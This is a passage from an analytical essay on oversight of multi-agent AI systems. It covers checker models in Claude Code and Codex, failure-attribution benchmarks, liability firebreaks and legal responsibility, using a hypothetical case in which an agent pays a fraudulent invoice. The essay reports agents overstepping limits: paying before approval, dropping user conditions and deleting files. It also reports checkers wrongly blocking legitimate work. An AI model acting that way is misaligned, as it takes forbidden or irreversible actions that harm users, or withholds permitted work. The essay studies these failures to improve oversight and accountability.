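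Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The better arrangement may have helped too. After adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 points better with it than with the plain log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Even with the best format, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The example also shows a gap in any check that judges calls one at a time, including Source. To close it, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file and compares the combined result with the user's restriction. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the harness used it to block actions, one agent's rate of completed violations fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

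### Automatic checks in Claude Code and Codex

If people approve nearly everything, a second model can answer most approval requests for them. Anthropic described such a system, Claude Code's auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, recent versions use it by default in terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

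The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. When Anthropic included that text in tests, the check caught fewer overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The check therefore needed the user's messages to identify which risky actions the user wanted. Google describes a similar arrangement for Chrome, in which a separate model receives only a description of the proposed action and vetoes it if it doesn't serve the user's stated goal.

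Claude Code adds two checks when a manager delegates to a sub-agent. Before the sub-agent starts, the checking model reviews the task and can block it. After the sub-agent finishes, the model reviews its actions before the manager reads the report. If the model finds a problem, the harness still delivers the report, but with a warning at the top. The warning can keep the manager from relying on bad work, but it can't undo an action the sub-agent has already taken, such as a payment. Claude Code also runs its ordinary checks on the sub-agent's individual actions while it works. Source compares every call with the user's request, whereas Claude Code relies on the check at delegation to establish that the user wanted the sub-agent's task done.

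The March version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. If that rate applied to every call, about 24% of 69-call runs would include at least one wrongful block. Claude Code therefore returns the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way, and involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

The check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved the difficulty described earlier of deciding whether consent covers a particular action. The company recommends against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

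Under Claude Code's current rules, an approval must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch an agent is about to overwrite, and it normally covers one action. "You can force-push" is too general to count. Under a comparable rule, "go ahead with the payments" would not authorize a payment to a new bank account unless the officer had mentioned that account. This makes mistaken consent less likely, but it also leads to more refusals that users will find pedantic.

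If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the check blocks deployment until the user lifts that limit in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But Anthropic warns that the checking model re-reads these limits from the conversation each time, so the check can lose a limit if compaction removes the message that set it. Source avoids this problem by storing its policy separately. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a rule that ordinary software enforces.

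OpenAI has built a similar check for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections. In artificial tests of overeager behaviour, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of the cases it should have. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may come to treat approval as another obstacle.

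### Vague requests

A check against the original request can restore a limit that a brief dropped, but it can't supply one that the user never expressed. The limits in MasDrift are explicit, which favours Source. Such checks do much worse when the request is unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately vague requests and found that it let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

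Vague requests are a problem for every remedy, since a manager writing a brief or a program issuing a credential has to interpret the same words. A check can at least lead to a question for the person who made the request. The instructions for MasDrift's policy-writing model settle some unclear cases in advance by stating that words such as "review", "plan" and "draft" don't authorise an external or irreversible action. An officer who wrote only "sort out these invoices" would then get a question before any money moved. That seems the right default for payments, though it would be tiresome for routine edits to a draft.

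### Plans that change for good reasons

A manager may legitimately change its approach halfway through, for example by dividing the forty invoices into five batches instead of four. This need not cause a problem if the check is based on the effects of actions, because both plans lead to the same draft.

But if the officer later says "pay all of them except invoice 14", a policy fixed at the start will still block those payments unless the harness updates it. MasDrift doesn't test this. The "original request" is best read as everything the officer has said so far, with later messages able to extend or withdraw earlier ones.

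*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles this by issuing permission in stages. Its system turns a request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted effects. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", it first issues a certificate for reading and summarising. It issues one for deletion only after the user has picked a record and confirmed. The officer's job would divide the same way, with one certificate for checking and drafting and another for paying a particular batch.

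Sometimes the agent finds a useful step that nobody requested. In Yan's study, one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The request didn't cover the call, yet 84 to 100% of participants approved it, depending on the group. Yan counts this as overreach, but a user who understands the question and says yes has granted new authority, so some of the approvals may have been sensible. A check against the original request can only show that an action is new, and the user then has to decide whether it is welcome.

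### A checker that also interprets

The most serious objection is that the check reintroduces the fault it is meant to repair, because Source's policy is itself a model's restatement, like the translated rules that South and colleagues propose for credentials. Zhu and Wang distinguish what the user expressed, what a model inferred from it, and the part of that inference which the system's fixed permissions allow. Code can guarantee that a certificate never exceeds the fixed permissions, but whether it stays within what the user meant depends on the model's inference.

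In Zhu and Wang's 306 trials with language models, no unsafe action ran to completion. The system still accepted authority it should have refused, at rates of 9 to 27%, but only for drafts that nobody executed. A stricter version removed these errors but also blocked much more legitimate work. Zhu and Wang conclude that precision in reading the request is the main remaining bottleneck.

One restatement is still better than several, and the user could review it, as with those translated rules. The policy-writing model also has no task to finish. In MasDrift, Source stopped at least 98% of the reserved calls agents attempted and allowed at least 95% of the required ones, counting a request for confirmation as a stop. Those are good figures for clear requests, but they would be worse wherever the checker and the agent misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, which is likely if one company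 trained both.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its check as a guarantee. For the officer's payments, a credential that stays invalid until the officer approves is safer than any model's reading of the request. The check is more useful for actions nobody thought to write a rule about, such as an e-mail asking a supplier to confirm its new bank account.

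## Who answers for what a sub-agent does

Suppose every safeguard fails and $30,000 leaves the company's account. The officer wrote "send nothing until I approve", but the manager's brief told the payments agent to "complete the payment batch". The agent paid invoices 11 to 20 before the officer had approved anything. Invoice 14 listed a new bank account, which belonged to a fraudster.

People who ask who is responsible for what a sub-agent does may mean any of four things. A party causes a loss if the loss would not have happened without something it did. The loss is traceable to a party if the records show what it did and when. A party is answerable if others can demand an explanation from it and expect it to put things right. A party is liable if a court can make it pay.

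| Question | Invoice 14 |
|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | The fraudster, the manager that dropped the condition, the payments agent that sent the order, and whoever gave a sub-agent the payment tool before approval |
| Where do the records lead? | The bank's records lead to the company. A full log from the harness leads to the manager's brief |
| Who is answerable? | Probably the head of finance, or whoever decided to let agents make payments |
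| Who is liable? | The fraudster, if anyone can find them. The company probably can't reclaim the money from the bank, which may have reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority. The software vendor may owe something under its contract |

The two agents appear only in the first two rows. A model can produce an explanation of what it did, but it can't compensate anyone, and nobody can sue it.

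### Finding the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned tracing failures into a task that researchers can score. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web searches or reading files. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

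Their definition relies on a hypothetical correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Then

(i, t) is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. In the invoice case, either a complete brief or a question from the payments agent would have prevented the payment. The brief came first, so the label goes to the manager. The decision to give a sub-agent the payment tool can't be labelled, because a person made it before the run began. If the payments agent had paid ten genuine invoices without approval, the run would count as a success unless the definition of failure included the officer's condition.

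The labelling was difficult even for the three experts, who spent about 84 hours on it, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. Of the automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, the best at finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best at finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

Newer methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which works backwards from the wrong result through the information that each step used. EMFA selects up to four suspect steps, and a model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects steps connected by handoffs or by repeated names and numbers, and leaves out most of the rest. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains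 a small network on a language model's internal activations as that model reads the log.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Who&When. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 52.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
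| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| ReCast | – | 45.4 | – | 33.3 |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 36.2 |

The last two methods also received the correct answer to each question, which an investigator often won't have. RAFFLES, an older method that Luo and colleagues re-ran for comparison, did best at finding the step in long runs.

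A stronger model alone doesn't solve the problem. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each long log in one go, it found the right step in only 2 of 58 runs. Long runs also remain difficult. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA named the right agent about half the time and the right step in 22 to 24% of runs, and it missed the right step by about 35 steps on average. ReCast scored 91.4% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but that benchmark uses planted errors, and ReCast had trained on other examples from it.

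These results are too weak to justify blaming a party based only on a model's output, but that output can save an investigator time. On one set of runs, the five steps ReCast ranked as most suspect included the labelled step 78% of the time.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, argues that a failure often has several valid causes, and that benchmarks with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are. The rule for choosing among causes is also open to dispute. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute a failure to a later agent, rather than to the earliest error, if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. If a reviewing agent had been assigned to check the manager's briefs and missed a mistake in them, Who&When's rule would still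 attribute the failure to the manager, while Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the reviewer. Their rule requires a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the loss, so it already includes a view of who is answerable.

The fault may also lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out errors in the test and the environment before blaming an agent, and leaves the final attribution to a human reviewer. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lists authority as a category of failure separate from a rule that the system's designers never supplied. The distinction affects the repair, since better briefs won't help if nobody told the system that payments need approval.

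None of the benchmarks tests whether a method can find the point where a user's limit disappeared. Finding that point may be easier than finding a reasoning error, because the investigator knows which sentence to look for. But in MasDrift, many agents apparently broke limits that had reached them intact, so searching for missing text would find nothing in those runs.

### What the log has to contain

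Many logs record only what each agent wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with full records. For each run, it stores the task, the system's code and design, and every agent's prompts and tools. For each step, it stores the acting agent, the complete input, the output, and any tool calls with their arguments, results and status.

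With all of this, their standard method found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the information about the system, it scored 54% and 17%. Re-running the system from a suspect step, to see whether a correction would have helped, raised step accuracy to 33%. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between the annotators' first labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

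An output-only log of the invoice job would show that the brief lacked the officer's condition, but not whether the condition was still in the manager's context window when it wrote the brief. Checking that requires the complete input to that step. If compaction had already removed the condition, the fault would lie in the summary, and changing how the manager writes briefs would not fix it.

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, holds that users must be able to tell what an agent did, under which authority and for what reason. To meet that standard for payments, a log would need several records beyond those in TraceElephant:

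- the officer's approvals and withdrawals, with their times
- each summary, together with the text it replaced
- the credential behind each payment, with the grants it depends on
- the name of the person who chose the tools and approval settings

A signed chain of credentials would supply part of this. The last item is easy to forget because it isn't an event in the run, but it may be the most useful for deciding who is answerable.

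### The liability firebreak

Even a perfect log doesn't make anyone pay for a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, addresses this for chains in which different parties run the agents. Suppose the company's agent hires a payments service, which in turn hires a service that verifies bank accounts. The company has no contract with the verification service. Under the proposal, each party is responsible for the subcontractors it hires, so if the verification service makes a mistake, the company claims its loss from the payments service, which then claims from the verification service.

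Checking works the same way. The payments service checks the verification service's work and sends the company a signed statement of the result. The signature proves who wrote the statement, but the statement is a summary by the payments service, which has an incentive to look careful. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how the payments service does its checking.

In a long chain, they warn, the distance between the user's intent and the final action can create an "accountability vacuum". A user can't reasonably audit a sub-agent many steps down the chain, and responsibility may become too diffuse to assign a failure to any one party. Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that agents act faster than people can intervene, and that the law assumes a sequence of human decisions.

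The proposed remedy is a liability firebreak, a point fixed in advance by contract where an agent must do one of two things:

1. accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user
2. stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority

A firebreak just before the payments agent would have helped with invoice 14. Either someone would have guaranteed the $30,000, or the officer would have been asked before the money moved, even though the brief no longer included the condition.

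One objection is that software can't accept liability. An agent owns nothing, so its promise to cover a loss is worthless unless a firm has agreed to pay. If the officer's company runs both the manager and the payments agent, the company would be insuring itself, and only stopping to ask would offer any protection.

Tomašev and colleagues have a partial answer. In their design, whoever takes on a task deposits money with a neutral party beforehand and loses it if a panel finds that the work was bad. Somebody has to supply that money, however, and it covers the loss only up to the amount deposited, so a deposit of $1,000 would leave $29,000 uncovered. A firm with little money could also guarantee far more than it can pay, so a firebreak would need proof of insurance or capital as well as a promise.

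A guarantor also has to charge enough to cover its expected losses. In an invented example, if an agent sends one payment in 10,000 wrongly and the average loss is $30,000, the guarantor has to charge at least $3 per payment. This works as long as the errors are independent. If a faulty model update causes the same mistake for thousands of customers in one afternoon, the guarantor owes all of them at once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few models could make failures coincide.

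Firebreaks at every hop would lead to approval fatigue, so their location matters too. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter ones for actions that nobody can undo, which would include most payments. The objection about software changes who has to carry out the proposal, but doesn't defeat it. Before a consequential action, either a solvent firm must have agreed to bear the loss or a person must have agreed to the action.

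### The deployer as principal

The deployer is whoever puts an agent to work, here the officer's company. The case for making the company pay for the loss is that it chose to use agents for payments, gains from the time they save, and could easily have prevented the loss by withholding the payment tool until the officer approved. The bank can't see the officer's instructions, and it would have to investigate its customers' prompts if it could never rely on an order from their agents.

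A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a reduced fare. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* also implies that the deployer is responsible, since it treats a program as its user's instrument. Under its rules for human subagents, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent's acts can bind the principal as well. If a human bookkeeper had told an assistant to pay early, the company might have had to honour the payment, but it could have claimed the loss from the bookkeeper. With a manager model in the bookkeeper's place, the company has the same obligation to the bank but no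 intermediary from whom it can claim the loss.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt examines the comparison in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Human agents often know more than their principals, have discretion and may be disloyal. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt argues that these tools may not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. A bonus won't motivate the payments agent, and the officer can't read its transcript before the money has gone. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

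A deployer that must pay for every mistake will be careful about which tools it gives its agents, but it can't retrain a model that writes poor briefs for its sub-agents. This weakens the case for holding the deployer solely responsible.

### The developer as manufacturer

A developer can protect every user at once by changing the product. After Codex deleted users' files, for example, OpenAI changed it to check the target of a deletion command. A developer also learns about failures from all its customers and can spread the cost of compensation among them.

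The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes such claims easier by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claimants will probably need these presumptions, because the tracing methods often pick the wrong step.

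But the directive wouldn't cover invoice 14. It compensates individuals, not companies, for injury, damage to property and lost data, and it excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes. A developer whose agent emptied a live customer database would therefore have no claim, though a European whose agent deleted the family photographs might. The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but it has withdrawn that proposal, as Medsker and Virmani note.

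Deciding what counts as a defect will be hard. Every model sometimes drops a limit, so one dropped limit is little evidence of a defect. A court would have to decide whether, for example, dropping one limit in a hundred briefs is worse than users are entitled to expect. The deployer may also have contributed to the harm, for example by choosing a cheap model to write the summaries or, as in most of the Codex deletions, by giving the agent full access without a sandbox.

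### Contracts along the chain

Firms can also divide the risk among themselves, as Tomašev and colleagues assume they will. This lets them assign each risk to whichever firm can prevent it most cheaply. The payments service might accept losses from wrong account numbers, while the officer's company accepts losses from its own unclear instructions. A general rule of law can't easily make such distinctions for every type of work.

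In practice, the stronger party tends to write the contract. Many software vendors limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A company that pays $200 a month could then recover at most $2,400 of its $30,000.

Contracts also don't bind outsiders. The genuine supplier behind invoice 14 still hasn't been paid and can demand the money from the company, whatever the company agreed with its vendor. Where the Product Liability Directive applies, a developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

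How well contracts work depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems run by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Contracts suit organisations that have agreed on rules. On the open internet, an agent may deal with another agent whose owner nobody can identify, so claims can't be passed any further along the chain.

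The three approaches mostly govern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Outsiders can claim against the deployer, the deployer can claim against its suppliers, and injured individuals can also claim against the developer. For invoice 14, the company would bear the loss first and recover whatever its contracts allow. That seems fair for a company with a finance department, which could have kept the payment tool locked, but harsher for a consumer who accepted the default settings.

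### Blame and the nearest human

Inside the company, the blame may fall on someone with very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the automated system. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The pilots got much of the blame, although the autopilot had disconnected and left them with a situation they were poorly prepared for.

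The finance officer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the officer did approve the batch, after reading a one-page summary that didn't mention the new account on invoice 14. The log would show a clear approval with a name and a time. No one would notice the omission unless they compared the summary with the sub-agent's transcript.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains "merely to absorb liability". They add that people who intervene only in rare emergencies lose the routine experience they need to handle them. Medsker and Virmani make a related objection to the word "autonomous", which they say draws attention away from the people who trained the model, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. The experiments on approval support these concerns. Most testers let a clearly dangerous command through, so an approval is weak evidence that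 the person understood the action.

There are good replies. The nearest human sometimes does have control. An officer who knew about the new account, could have phoned the supplier and approved the payment anyway has made a real mistake, and excusing every such approval would remove a reason to check. Employers also usually have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so an employed officer risks a reprimand or a job more than the $30,000. (A sole trader has no such protection.)

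Somebody also has to explain the loss to the supplier and change the process, and that person need not be to blame. As Mateescu puts it, delegation redistributes responsibility and doesn't suppress it. Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation can help us judge how much an approval should count against the person who gave it. Among other things, users must be able to follow what the agents did, interrupt or refuse an action, and keep the skills they need to judge it.

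An officer should answer for approving a payment if they saw the changed account number, had time to check it and could reject that payment without stopping the other 39. If the screen showed only "10 invoices match" and a button, the people who designed the screen should answer for the payment as well.
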